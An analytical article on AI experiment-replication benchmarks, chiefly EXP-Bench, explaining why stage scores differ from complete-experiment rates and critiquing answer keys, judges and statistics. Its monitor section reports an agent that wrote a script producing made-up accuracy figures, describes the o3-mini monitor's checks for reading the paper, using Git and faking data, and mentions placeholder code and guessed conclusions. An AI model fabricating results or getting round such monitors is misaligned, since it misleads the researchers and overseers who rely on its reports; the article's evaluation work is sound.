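# Stage Scores Versus Complete, Working Experiments in Benchmarks of AI Research Replication

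## What these benchmarks ask and the two kinds of score they give

An experiment-replication benchmark tests whether an AI system can carry out experiments that researchers have already published. Because the original code and results exist, a grader can compare the system's work with a known answer, which is impossible for research that is still open. Many of these benchmarks use machine learning experiments, which consist of running programs on data and need no laboratory.

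The benchmarks give two kinds of score: an average over the parts of an experiment, and the share of experiments in which everything was right. The two can differ greatly. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems built on the language models of early 2025. The best scores on single parts, such as the design or the code, were between 20 and 35 per cent, but at most 0.5 per cent of the experiments were correct in every part and also ran.

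We can't tell from those figures whether AI systems that can do the pieces of research have trouble putting them together. Because of how the scores are produced, the figures could be the same even if combining the pieces were easy.

### What the agent gets and what it hands in

A task starts from a published paper and the code its authors released, some or all of which the benchmark's makers remove. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) replaces the bodies of chosen functions with a line that raises an error. The system gets this code, the command that starts the experiment, and the paper without its numerical results. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiment and report numbers within 5 per cent of those the original code produces. Kon and colleagues also withhold the paper, and give the system a research question, an outline of the method and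 the code without the scripts for that experiment. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides the paper but none of the code, and gives partial credit for whatever the system rebuilds.

The system under test is an agent, a language model that works in a loop. It reads the task, takes an action such as opening a file or running a command, and uses the result to choose its next action. The software that runs this loop and supplies the tools is called the scaffold; OpenHands and IterativeAgent are two common examples. A score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together.

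The agent works inside a container, a closed-off software environment that gives every agent the same starting files. When the agent stops or runs out of time, its submission is graded. Usually a program reruns the submitted code in a fresh container, and an LLM judge (a second language model) compares the submission with an answer key. The key contains the reference design, code changes and conclusion that the benchmark's makers took from the original paper and its code.

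### One experiment in four stages

An ordinary experiment in a paper might test whether a program that sorts photographs into ten classes makes fewer mistakes if its training includes flipped and cropped copies of the photographs. The experiment compares two training methods, plain and augmented, on one dataset. An agent that repeats it goes through four stages, and the grader marks each of them.

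Design is the plan for what to vary (the augmentation), what to keep fixed (the network, the length of training and the test photographs) and what to measure (accuracy on photographs not used in training). Implementation is the code that carries out the plan, here a function that flips and crops photographs, a switch that turns it on and off, and a script that trains both versions. Execution is running the code. EXP-Bench checks this stage through executability, which only requires that the submitted code run in a clean environment and produce the expected kind of output, such as a file with two accuracies. Conclusion is the answer to the research question, for instance that augmentation raised accuracy by two percentage points.

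An agent can fail at one stage and still succeed at the others. It may plan a fair comparison and then write code that flips the test photographs as well. Correct code may still crash because a library is missing. An agent whose experiment never ran can still conclude that augmentation helps, since most people who know the field would guess that, and the guess may well match the answer key.

The grader usually checks each stage against a list of criteria, each of which a run either meets or does not. One criterion for the design stage could be "Both versions use the same network". A stage score is the average grade for one stage over all tasks, often the share of its criteria that the runs met. A run that meets four of ten design criteria gets 40 per cent for design, even though its design is incorrect.

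A conjunctive score, by contrast, gives credit only if a single run meets all of several requirements. The strictest version is the complete-experiment rate, the share of tasks in which a single run met every requirement of every stage.

### Why averages do not fix the complete rate

Examiners face the same choice. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* distinguishes compensatory scoring, where a strong paper can make up for a weak one in a composite mark, from conjunctive scoring, where a candidate must pass every component. People also do much worse under conjunctive scoring. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* describes an examination in which 13 trainee surgeons performed operations at eight stations. Pass rates at the single stations ranged from 31 to 100 per cent. Nine trainees reached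 the overall pass mark, but only one passed all eight stations. Requiring the same person to pass every station was enough to produce this fall. The stations were separate operations, so the result gives little reason to think that the trainees had trouble combining them.

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts five experiments, with one run each. For simplicity, each stage receives either a pass or a fail.

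| Run | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | fail | fail | no |
| 2 | fail | pass | pass | fail | no |
| 3 | fail | fail | pass | pass | no |
| 4 | fail | fail | fail | pass | no |
| 5 | pass | fail | fail | fail | no |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

Now move the same eight passes into different rows, without changing how many each column has.

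| Run | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| 3 | fail | fail | fail | fail | no |
| 4 | fail | fail | fail | fail | no |
| 5 | fail | fail | fail | fail | no |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Every stage score is still 40 per cent, but the complete rate has risen from zero to 40 per cent. It could also be 20 per cent, if only one run were complete. It can't exceed 40 per cent, because each complete run needs a pass in every column and each column has only two. So these stage scores limit how high the complete rate can be, but they don't determine its value.

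Partial credit makes stage scores an even weaker guide to how many runs produce a complete experiment. Suppose each of the five runs meets four of the ten criteria in every stage. The stage scores are again 40 per cent, but no run has got any stage fully right, so swapping whole stages between runs would not produce a complete experiment. Someone who sees only the averages cannot tell this case from those in the two tables.

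A score labelled "full" may not require a complete experiment. In *PAPERBENCHX*, a replication benchmark for the natural sciences and robotics, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) report a "partial score", the average weighted score over all tasks, and a "full rate", the share of tasks with a weighted score above 90 per cent. A run can therefore miss criteria that carry almost a tenth of the weight and still count as full. This makes the full rate a compensatory score with a high pass mark, which is more lenient than a complete-experiment rate.

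### Same-run conjunctions and isolated-part tests

The last column in the two tables adds no new observation, because a run is complete if and only if its four stages passed. This is a same-run conjunction, meaning that the whole is defined as the joint success of parts that the grader marked in the same run. No run can pass every part and fail as a whole, so the comparison cannot show any separate difficulty in combining the parts.

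Combining the stages may still have been hard. If an agent loses track of its plan while debugging, it may miss criteria in the implementation stage, which lowers its implementation score. A stage score from a whole run therefore reflects how the agent did on that stage while also handling the others. It cannot be used to determine how the agent would have done on that stage alone.

An isolated-part test has the agent do one part of a task with everything else supplied correctly. The result can then be compared with the agent's result on the whole task, which is set separately. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a simple example from outside research. It tells language models that a garage holds 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and asks how many items must go into a weatherproof cabinet if all the electrical ones belong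 there. The answer is five. It also tests each step alone, first asking which kinds of item are electrical, and then, with those kinds already named, how many electrical items there are. The paper's compositionality gap is the share of questions where a model gets both steps right in isolation, minus the share of whole questions it gets right.

The subtraction starts from how often both steps are right, rather than from the average of their scores, so it already accounts for the requirement that everything be right at once. Any remaining gap must have another explanation. One possibility is that the whole questions are harder to understand. To check this, Alazraki and colleagues gave the whole questions and the separate steps to 45 people.

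The same subtraction would work for the five invented experiments. Suppose the agent passes all four stages in isolation on two of them. If it also completes two experiments when it works from start to finish, the test shows no loss from combining the stages. If it completes none, the gap is 40 percentage points. Some of that gap could be chance, since language models do not give the same answer every time. Evaluators would need to run each stage and the whole experiment several times before attributing the gap to combining the stages.

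Research tasks add a complication, because later stages use what earlier stages produced. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a project into seven stages and runs agents in two modes. The agent either builds on its own earlier work or starts each stage afresh, with documents derived from the original paper in place of its earlier outputs. An agent that does worse in the first, end-to-end mode may have inherited its own mistakes, or the length of the task may have made its work worse in some other way. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these two causes. It feeds correct intermediate results into an analysis of fly behaviour that an agent has built from end to end. If the last stage now works, the inherited errors caused the failure. If it still fails, and the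 agent can do that stage when it is the only task, something about the larger task has hurt the agent's work on that stage.

*SWE-Cycle* (2026), which concerns software repair, subtracts the isolated score from the full-cycle score for each stage. The difference can be positive because running the program exposes faults in the set-up, which the agent can then go back and fix.

Tests of isolated parts are sound only if the parts add up to the whole. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) breaks mathematics problems into steps, tests each step alone, and then poses the full problem with a list of the steps and their answers. It leaves out the final step, which joins the intermediate results, because that step's answer is essentially the answer to the problem. A model that fails the full problem may therefore be bad at combining results, or it may just be unable to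 do the final step, which was not tested on its own.

The term "composition gap" has more than one meaning. Wang and colleagues use it for problems that a model cannot solve although it can do every tested step, while Wu and colleagues use it for a shortfall within single runs. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish between local results, verified completion of the whole, and interactions between stages, which the term conflates.

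### Why the difference matters for estimates of automation

People use such scores to make decisions, or may soon. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) treat capability evaluations as leading indicators of whether AI could take over AI research, but warn that benchmark results may not reflect automation in practice. They have in mind companies that must judge whether human review is keeping pace with AI-generated work, and governments that must decide what companies should report. Starace and colleagues suggest using replication scores as a measure in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

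Forecasters will overrate an agent, possibly by a huge factor, if they read a stage score of 35 per cent as the share of experiments it could handle unattended. If they take a complete rate of 0.5 per cent as proof that agents lack some special skill of integration, they may expect a long wait for that skill, when ordinary improvement within each stage might be enough. A researcher who checks the design and repairs the code before each new stage can get a lot out of an agent that almost never finishes an experiment alone, so the isolated stage scores are the relevant ones for that researcher.

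Figures from inside AI companies raise the same problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that Anthropic has reported the automation of its research tasks only as aggregate shares, which can conceal closed loops, where AI does all the work in a line of research. If AI leads 40 per cent of the tasks at every stage, humans may still lead some tasks in every project, or AI may lead every task in two projects out of five. The paper proposes publishing automation levels for each category of task and flagging every line of research in which AI leads all the tasks.

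## How EXP-Bench builds and grades an experiment

EXP-Bench has 461 tasks, which Kon and colleagues took from 51 papers presented in 2024 at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the main machine learning conferences. The answer keys contain 12,737 individually graded items, about 28 per task. Experts would need a very long time to write and mark that many by hand, so language models did most of the task writing and grading. A low score can therefore result from a faulty answer key or a mistake by the judge, as well as from poor work by the agent.

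### From a paper to a task

Kon and colleagues chose influential papers with public code, using citation counts and the code's popularity on GitHub. Popular code is more likely to work, but it is also more likely to be in the training data of the language models being tested. An agent might then rewrite a missing script partly from memory, and the grading would not detect it.

OpenAI's o3-mini model read each paper and extracted the research questions in several passes, because the details of an experiment tend to be spread over many pages. It began with the paper's broad findings. Then it went through the evaluation sections one subsection at a time, classifying each as either a possible research question or background on how the experiments worked. Finally, it searched the whole paper again, including the appendices, for settings it had missed. This produced a question, an outline of the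 method and an expected outcome.

An agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then looked for the code needed to answer the question. It had the complete repository, the expected outcome, a terminal, a web browser and a PDF reader. In a summary of the project, Kon and colleagues describe this as a constrained search. The agent only had to work out which existing scripts produce the known result, rather than invent an experiment. It returned a list of scripts and instructions for running them.

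The pipeline ran these scripts in a clean container and compared the output with what the paper reports. If the run failed, the agent revised its choice of scripts and tried again until a run succeeded. It then traced the structure of the working scripts and turned it into a list of steps in plain English, which serves as the answer key for the implementation stage. Where the agent found no matching scripts, people instead checked by hand that the question fitted the paper. Kon and colleagues do not report how many tasks were handled this way.

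People also reviewed every finished task. The manual work took about two hours per paper early in the project and about 20 minutes by the end. Papers averaged nine tasks, so 20 minutes allows little more than two minutes per task. In that time, a reviewer can check that the question and conclusion match the paper, but can hardly compare 28 items with the code.

The reviewers found many errors while developing the pipeline. One question gave away the result by asking whether a forecasting method needs about 34.64 per cent less computation than a rival. One answer key required a script that the agent would not have. Some instructions left out settings the agent needed, and some expected outcomes did not match the source paper. The final pipeline includes fixes for these kinds of error, but Kon and colleagues do not estimate how many errors remain.

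The last step is masking, which removes the scripts in the answer key and files such as the README that explain how to run them. Each agent can use four Nvidia A40 graphics processors and has 40 minutes. Some of the source papers needed far more than that. One studied attacks that make language models ignore their safety training, and the dataset's notes recommend 50 processors for it and estimate that the experiments take about 55,000 processor hours. A single task may need only a small part of this, but some tasks may not fit into 40 minutes.

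### A task on vehicles that share what they detect

Kon and colleagues print two tasks in full. One concerns HEAL, a system that lets vehicles with different sensors pool what they detect. The vehicles can combine their data only if each knows where the others are. The research question is whether HEAL still detects objects well when these positions are slightly wrong. The method is to add gradually larger random errors to each vehicle's position and heading, and compare HEAL with baseline systems that have no protection against such errors. The expected outcome is that HEAL keeps its state-of-the-art accuracy.

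The agent also gets much more detailed instructions. They call for a script that tests errors of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres and degrees, measures detection accuracy at three thresholds, saves pictures of some of the detections and writes the results to a file. The script should accept a choice of fusion method, which is how the vehicles combine their data, and offer a Laplace distribution for the errors as well as the usual Gaussian one.

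The answer key has three parts:

- The design part lists two constants (the dataset and the HEAL architecture), four independent variables (position error, heading error, error distribution and fusion method) and one dependent variable (detection accuracy at the three thresholds).
- The implementation part has 14 steps, from reading the command-line options to saving the results. Each step refers to line numbers in one original script.
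- The conclusion part is the expected outcome.

Every variable in the design part already appears in the question, the method or the instructions, so an agent can get full marks for design by picking out the variables and labeling them correctly. This is a much narrower skill than coming up with a good experiment.

An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a script much like the original, except in how it combines the two kinds of error. The original pairs them, 0.2 metres with 0.2 degrees and so on, which makes four conditions. The agent's script tests every combination, which makes 16. This is also valid and arguably better, because it can separate the effect of a wrong position from that of a wrong heading. The answer key lists the error levels without specifying whether to pair them, so either version fits it.

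### How the monitor looks for cheating

The run failed anyway. The agent had written a second script to carry out the whole experiment, and after the real evaluation this script created results files with accuracy figures the agent had made up. EXP-Bench checks for such cases with a monitor, o3-mini, which is instructed to read the log of everything the agent did and look for three kinds of violation.

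The monitor checks for three behaviors. The first is opening the research paper, which contains the answer. The second is using Git, which stores earlier versions of the code that may still include the masked scripts. The third is presenting fake data, placeholder data or results already in the repository as the outcome of an experiment. The monitor returns true or false for each, with its reasons. If the agent faked data, the monitor also looks in the log for an explanation, such as the language model refusing to do the task on ethical grounds.

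The monitor's instructions forbid "any Git operations", a rule broad enough to cover a harmless command that lists the files an agent has changed. In the HEAL run, the monitor found the word "git" in the log but no sign that the agent had used Git, so the word alone does not trigger a violation. Kon and colleagues do not report how many runs the monitor failed over harmless commands.

A run that fails the check never reaches the execution test, but it is less clear whether it also loses its marks for design, implementation and conclusion. Kon and colleagues write that the judge grades these once the monitor has established integrity. But they also attribute some high design and implementation scores to OpenHands agents often giving plausible answers without running the experiment, so at least some runs without a real experiment must have kept their marks.

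### What the judge and the validator measure

Kon and colleagues then use o3-mini again for grading. They define the design score D and the implementation score I as proportions of criteria met, but call the third score, C, simply "conclusion correctness", so it is unclear whether a task can earn partial credit for a conclusion. The answer is in the judge's instructions, which they print in an appendix.

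| Score | What the grader compares | Result for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Design (D) | The agent's list of variables with the one in the key | A whole percentage from 0 to 100 |
| Implementation (I) | The agent's code changes with the steps in the key | A whole percentage from 0 to 100 |
| Conclusion (C) | The agent's conclusion with the expected outcome | Correct or incorrect |
| Execution (E) | The agent's code, run in a clean container, with the expected kind of output | Passes or fails |

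An average C of 20 per cent therefore means that a fifth of the conclusions were correct, but D can average 20 per cent without a single design being correct.

The instructions for D are also ambiguous about the denominator. The judge should count how many items in the agent's design match the key and return "the percentage of correct items", which could mean a percentage of the items in the key or of those the agent listed. If the key has ten items and an agent names eight of them along with four others, it scores 80 per cent on the first reading and 67 per cent on the second. The main text defines D as the proportion of design criteria met, which favours the first reading.

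The definition of an item is also unclear. The HEAL design has seven variables, but 19 items if each error level, fusion method and accuracy threshold counts separately. An agent that leaves out the fusion method loses about 14% of the marks if the judge counts variables, and about 21% if it counts values. The judge has to choose between the two for each task, and may not always choose the same one.

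To score I, the judge checks the agent's code changes for each step in the key. It has the original scripts as a reference, but the agent's code does not have to match them. Its instructions are to focus on the intent and accept different names for files and functions. All steps have equal weight, so in the HEAL task, saving pictures of the detections counts as much as setting the error levels, although only the error levels affect the answer to the research question.

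When the agent's log or code changes are too long for o3-mini to process at once, the software splits them into pieces and passes o3-mini's findings from each piece to the next. The grade for a long submission therefore depends on o3-mini's notes about code that is no longer in its input.

Kon and colleagues do not report how often o3-mini's marks agree with those of human experts. They used o3-mini both to extract the tasks and to mark the answers, and it is also the model behind the agent that came first in their ranking. The agent may have earned that place, but a judge that favours answers in its own style would produce the same result, and they did not test for this. Repeating the grading with a judge from another company would be a simple check, since o3-mini is only the default judge in the evaluation code.

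E comes from a separate program, the validator, which runs the agent's code in a new container. A library that the agent installed by hand while working may be missing there unless the agent's set-up script installs it again, so code that worked for the agent can fail the test. Requiring the code to run in a new container is reasonable, since other researchers would have the same problem.

A pass reveals little about the quality of the experiment, since the validator does not check whether the numbers are right.

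### Scores that require several things in one run

Kon and colleagues combine the four scores in several ways. For task $i$, let $d_i$ and $m_i$ be the shares of the design and implementation items that the run met. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the conclusion is correct and 0 if not, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the code passes the execution test and 0 if not. An expression in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. With $N$ graded tasks, of which the validator ran $n$, the scores are:

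$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i \qquad\qquad I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i$$

$$C\cdot D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i\,[d_i=1] \qquad\qquad I\cdot E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{run}} [m_i=1]\,e_i$$

$$\text{All}\checkmark=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i [d_i=1]\,[m_i=1]\,c_i$$

$$\text{All}\cdot E\checkmark=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{run}} [d_i=1]\,[m_i=1]\,c_i\,e_i$$

All✓ is the share of tasks in which the design, implementation and conclusion are all fully correct. All·E✓ also requires that the code run, so it is EXP-Bench's rate of complete, working experiments.

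Suppose an agent names five of the seven variables in the HEAL task, completes 13 of the 14 steps, reaches the correct conclusion and submits code that runs. It gets 71 per cent for design, 93 per cent for implementation and full marks for conclusion and execution, but zero on all four combined scores.

Two details of these formulas are inferences from the published results. The first is that I·E gives no partial credit. Kon and colleagues describe it as showing "whether" an implementation is both suitable and executable, without stating a cut-off. When IterativeAgent used Amazon's Nova Pro model, the code ran in 18.1 per cent of 215 tasks, or about 39 of them, but I·E was 0.0. If partial implementations counted, a score that low would mean that almost all of those 39 programs contained practically nothing the key requires. Full marks is the natural cut-off, because All✓ counts tasks that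 are "fully correct". The formula for C·D assumes the same.

The other inference is that the scores that include E are averages over only the tasks the validator ran. It ran only some of them, because running the code takes a lot of time and the monitor had already ruled out some of the runs. For one agent's reinforcement learning tasks, All·E✓ is 3.0 per cent and All✓ is 2.0 per cent. This would be impossible if both scores covered the same tasks, since every run that meets All·E✓ also meets All✓. A comparison between the two scores therefore mixes the effect of requiring working code with the effect of changing the set of tasks.

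### Why the single scores were not enough

Kon and colleagues introduced the combined scores because an agent can easily score well on C or E alone for the wrong reasons. For example, it can guess the correct conclusion. In the HEAL task, the expected answer is that the system remains robust, which is easy to guess because researchers seldom publish a paper to report that their system breaks down. C·D excludes some of these correct guesses by also requiring a correct design.

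Execution has a similar weakness, because a program can run without doing anything useful. For example, the second task that Kon and colleagues print in full asks for a small speech recogniser that distinguishes recordings of "yes" and "no" and gets less than 1 per cent of the words wrong. The instructions call for a network with three convolutional layers, which process short stretches of sound, and one final layer. Kon and colleagues write that an agent running on Nova Pro built the model correctly, but the code they print beside this remark is a single simple layer under a comment with the word "placeholder". The layer takes 40 numbers as input, while the task's audio features have 23. Such a file loads without an error and can run as long as it never receives the real recordings. Under I·E, this kind of code earns no credit even if it runs.

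In *ScienceAgentBench*, another benchmark, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had agents write programs for data analysis tasks taken from published research. One agent's programs ran properly in 92.2 per cent of the tasks but solved only 32.4 per cent. The models of 2024 were much weaker than current ones, so these figures are no guide to what agents can do today, but they show that an agent's execution rate can be almost three times its success rate.

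The other argument for combined scores is that they are more stable, but it is weaker than it looks because part of that stability is arithmetic. Kon and colleagues found that C and E varied a lot while C·D and I·E varied much less, and concluded that the combined scores are a more reliable signal. But a pass-or-fail score with an average of $p$ has a standard deviation from task to task of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.40 when a fifth of the runs pass and 0.20 when 4 per cent do. Because such a score varies less as its average approaches zero, the case for combined scores has to rest on what they rule out.

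Even All·E✓ does not test whether the conclusion follows from the output of the agent's code. The judge compares the conclusion with the key, and the validator checks that the code runs. An agent could design and program the experiment correctly, run out of time before the results came in, and guess the right answer. If the monitor did not flag it, this would count as a complete experiment.

### One set of scripts as the answer key

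The main objection to this grading method is that it treats one experimental design as the right one. Researchers can usually answer a question in several ways, such as by varying different factors, using another measure, or adding a comparison that the original paper left out. EXP-Bench takes its answer key from the original paper's scripts, so an agent with a different but valid design may lose marks.

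The HEAL task suggests that this is a real problem. Kon and colleagues describe the experiment with the dataset and architecture as constants, position error and heading error as independent variables, and detection accuracy as the dependent variable. This design is sensible and answers the research question. But their answer key lists two more independent variables, the error distribution and the fusion method. Both are command-line options in the original script, and the research question mentions only Gaussian errors. A strict judge would give their own description 71 per cent because it names only five of the seven variables.

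In the speech task, the labels in the key are doubtful too. The agent has to train one network, and the instructions set its architecture, its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network during training) and an approximate number of training rounds. The key lists all three as independent variables, although the experiment does not compare different values of any of them. An agent could reasonably call them constants, but it might lose marks if the judge requires its labels to match the key.

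A key taken from existing scripts can also be too lenient. The method for the HEAL task includes a comparison with baseline systems, and the claim that HEAL's accuracy is state of the art depends on it. None of the 14 implementation steps mentions a baseline, because the key comes from a script that evaluates one model at a time. An agent could skip the comparison and still get full marks for implementation.

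Kon and colleagues limit this problem in several ways. The detailed instructions steer agents towards the original design, so an agent that follows them closely is less likely to depart from the key. The judge accepts variations in the code if they serve the same purpose, and compares conclusions by meaning. During development, Kon and colleagues also removed steps that were too specific, such as a requirement to use eight processors. For most tasks, the scripts behind the key have presumably run and produced the published result, so agents don't have to match an experiment that never worked.

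None of this helps an agent whose design is valid but differs from the key. The judge has one list of variables and is not told to consider whether another list would answer the question equally well. It may even treat additions as mistakes. Kon and colleagues list one addition, a ResNet-50 network (a standard image classifier) that the key did not mention, among the common design errors, and they take such cases as a sign that agents cannot tell essential factors from noise. Some of these additions may well have been pointless, but others could have been useful comparisons. The human reviewers can't resolve this either, because they check whether the key matches the paper, not whether other designs would also work.

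Experts could estimate how often valid designs are rejected by reviewing a sample of rejected designs and marking those that would have answered the question. Kon and colleagues report no such review, so the share of design failures that are valid designs differing from the key is unknown. This error could also be smaller than errors that raise scores, such as credit for guessed conclusions.

Other benchmarks avoid part of the problem by grading different things. Kim and colleagues grade only the final numbers, so an agent can write the missing functions in any way that reproduces the result. This works because they fix the design in advance and leave the agent only the code to fill in. HeurekaBench, from the Brbic Lab at EPFL in Switzerland, has open-ended questions about scientific datasets. Its judge splits both the agent's answer and the reference answer into single facts. The agent gets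 the highest score if its answer contains every reference fact and contradicts none. Additional findings don't lower the score unless they conflict with the reference.

A similar rule for EXP-Bench's design stage would protect agents that add a sensible comparison, but not agents that leave out a variable the question never required, like the fusion method in the HEAL task. An agent that leaves one out loses a few points on the stage scores but fails the whole task on All✓ and All·E✓. A typical key has about 28 items, so there are many chances for this to happen.

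## What EXP-Bench found: stage scores and complete experiments

Kon and colleagues tested seven agents under these rules, each pairing one of two scaffolds with one of five language models available in early 2025. They ran all five models in OpenHands, but only Claude 3.5 Haiku and Nova Pro in IterativeAgent, using a version that Starace and colleagues had configured to keep agents from stopping early. They didn't run the two best models in the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, in IterativeAgent, so the results can't show whether that scaffold would have helped those models.

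All values in the table are percentages, except the number of runs that the validator executed. I·E requires fully correct code that runs, All✓ requires full marks for everything except execution, and All·E✓ is the complete-experiment rate.

| Agent | Runs executed | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | I·E | All✓ | All·E✓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, o3-mini | 420 | 18.4 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
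| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 235 | 16.0 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 13.4 | 14.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| OpenHands, Nova Pro | 56 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 237 | 20.6 | 26.2 | 9.3 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek R1 | 140 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IterativeAgent, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 111 | 6.4 | 20.6 | 25.2 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
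| IterativeAgent, Nova Pro | 215 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 18.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

### The best scores belong to different agents

The well-known range of 20 to 35 per cent refers to the highest score at each stage. Those scores were 20.6 per cent for design, with Claude 3.5 Haiku; 35.0 for implementation and 33.2 for execution, both with Claude 3.7 Sonnet; and 21.0 for conclusion, with o3-mini. No agent reached 20 per cent in all four stages. The median scores across the seven agents were 16.0 per cent for design, 20.3 for implementation, 18.1 for execution and 13.4 for conclusion.

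The complete-experiment rate of 0.5 per cent is for OpenHands with o3-mini, whose stage scores range from 15.0 to 21.0. Comparing 0.5 with 35 therefore means comparing one agent's complete-experiment rate with another agent's code score.

The scaffold also had a large effect on scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 20.6 per cent for design in OpenHands but 6.4 in IterativeAgent, while its execution score rose from 9.3 to 25.2. Nova Pro's design score was 18.2 in OpenHands and 0.1 in IterativeAgent. Nova Pro could presumably list an experiment's variables in either scaffold, so the agent probably scored 0.1 because it hardly ever handed in a usable design.

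Kon and colleagues attribute the difference to how long the agents worked. They write that OpenHands agents often stopped early with a plausible answer, while IterativeAgent often used the full time. Their timings don't fit this very well, because the median IterativeAgent run lasted about 26 minutes with either model, less than OpenHands took with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (30 minutes) or DeepSeek R1 (31 minutes).

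### Three complete experiments

With so few successes, counts are more informative than percentages. The 0.5 per cent figure represents two complete experiments in 420 runs, and the 0.4 per cent figure represents one in 235. The other five agents completed none. In total, three of the 1,414 runs that the validator executed were complete.

Kon and colleagues also break the scores down by research area. Of these three experiments, OpenHands with o3-mini completed one in causality and one in generative models. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the third, in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error.

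That single run accounts for the uneven reinforcement learning scores mentioned earlier. It was one of 51 graded tasks, which gives 2.0 per cent for All✓, and one of 33 executed tasks, which gives 3.0 per cent for All·E✓. The agent's other scores in that area fit the same denominators. For example, its conclusion score of 17.6 per cent is nine out of 51, and its execution score of 27.3 per cent is nine out of 33.

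Leaving execution aside, nine runs in the breakdown were correct in everything, six with o3-mini and three with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three of the nine also passed the execution test, and these are the complete experiments. Another three, all with o3-mini, must have failed it, because the validator ran every graded task in their areas. The remaining three either failed the test or never went through it.

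The three known failures are puzzling because the agent submitted a correct conclusion with code that didn't work. The scores don't show how this happened. The code may have worked in the agent's own container and then failed in the new one, perhaps because a library was missing, or the agent may have guessed the conclusion.

The published figures have some inconsistencies, but none is large enough to change the overall result. Kon and colleagues say the averages cover all 461 tasks, but o3-mini's average of 1.4 per cent is not a possible share of 461, since six tasks would be 1.3 per cent and seven would be 1.5. The results by area fit six out of about 430, so about 30 tasks seem to be missing from its average. DeepSeek R1 has an All✓ of 0.9 per cent in deep learning, which is one task, but 0.0 overall, when one task should give 0.2.

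### Which rankings the counts can support

Kon and colleagues report no margins of error for the complete-experiment rate. The exact binomial method gives these 95 per cent intervals:

| Agent | Complete experiments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, o3-mini | 2 of 420 | 0.06 to 1.7% |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 of 235 | 0.01 to 2.3% |
| OpenHands, Nova Pro | 0 of 56 | 0 to 6.4% |
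| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 of 237 | 0 to 1.5% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 140 | 0 to 2.6% |
| IterativeAgent, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 of 111 | 0 to 3.3% |
| IterativeAgent, Nova Pro | 0 of 215 | 0 to 1.7% |

The real uncertainty is larger. The method assumes that runs are independent, but tasks from the same paper share a codebase and probably tend to succeed or fail together. The executed runs may also be unrepresentative, because Kon and colleagues skipped many others to save time and don't explain how they chose which to execute.

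All seven rates were clearly low, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only one fewer success than o3-mini, from just over half as many attempts. In OpenHands, o3-mini's two successes against none for Claude 3.5 Haiku are also weak evidence of a difference. If the two were equally likely to complete an experiment, both successes would still go to o3-mini about 41 per cent of the time, because it had more executed runs.

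Kon and colleagues nevertheless rank the agents by All·E✓ and use the conclusion score to break ties. This puts OpenHands with Nova Pro in third place, although it never produced a fully correct implementation that ran. It beat Claude 3.5 Haiku on conclusions by 15.7 to 13.8 per cent, a difference of about eight tasks, and the conclusion score is the easiest to earn by guessing.

The results do support one comparison, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than o3-mini, contrary to the official ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote fully correct, working code in 35 of 235 executed runs (95 per cent interval about 11 to 20 per cent), and o3-mini did so in 12 of 420 (about 1.5 to 5 per cent). The two sets of executed tasks differ, which could explain some of the gap. But in causality, where the validator executed nine runs from each model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in six and o3-mini in one.

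### Correct code without a complete experiment

Of the 35 runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote fully correct, working code, only one was a complete experiment. The other 34 failed on the design, the conclusion or both. For o3-mini, 10 of the 12 runs with correct, working code failed in the same way.

These failures matter for interpreting the complete-experiment rate, because writing and running the code seems to be the hardest part of the job. An agent that has done both correctly has in effect chosen most of the variables, since they are in its code. It can still lose the design mark if its written list omits a variable or includes one the judge doesn't accept.

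In the nine causality tasks, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code ran in eight and was also fully correct in six. The model reached the correct conclusion in four. Six and four add up to more than nine, so at least one run must have had both correct, working code and the correct conclusion. Yet none of the nine runs counted as a complete experiment, so that run must have failed on design alone. The model's average design score on these tasks was 36.6 per cent.

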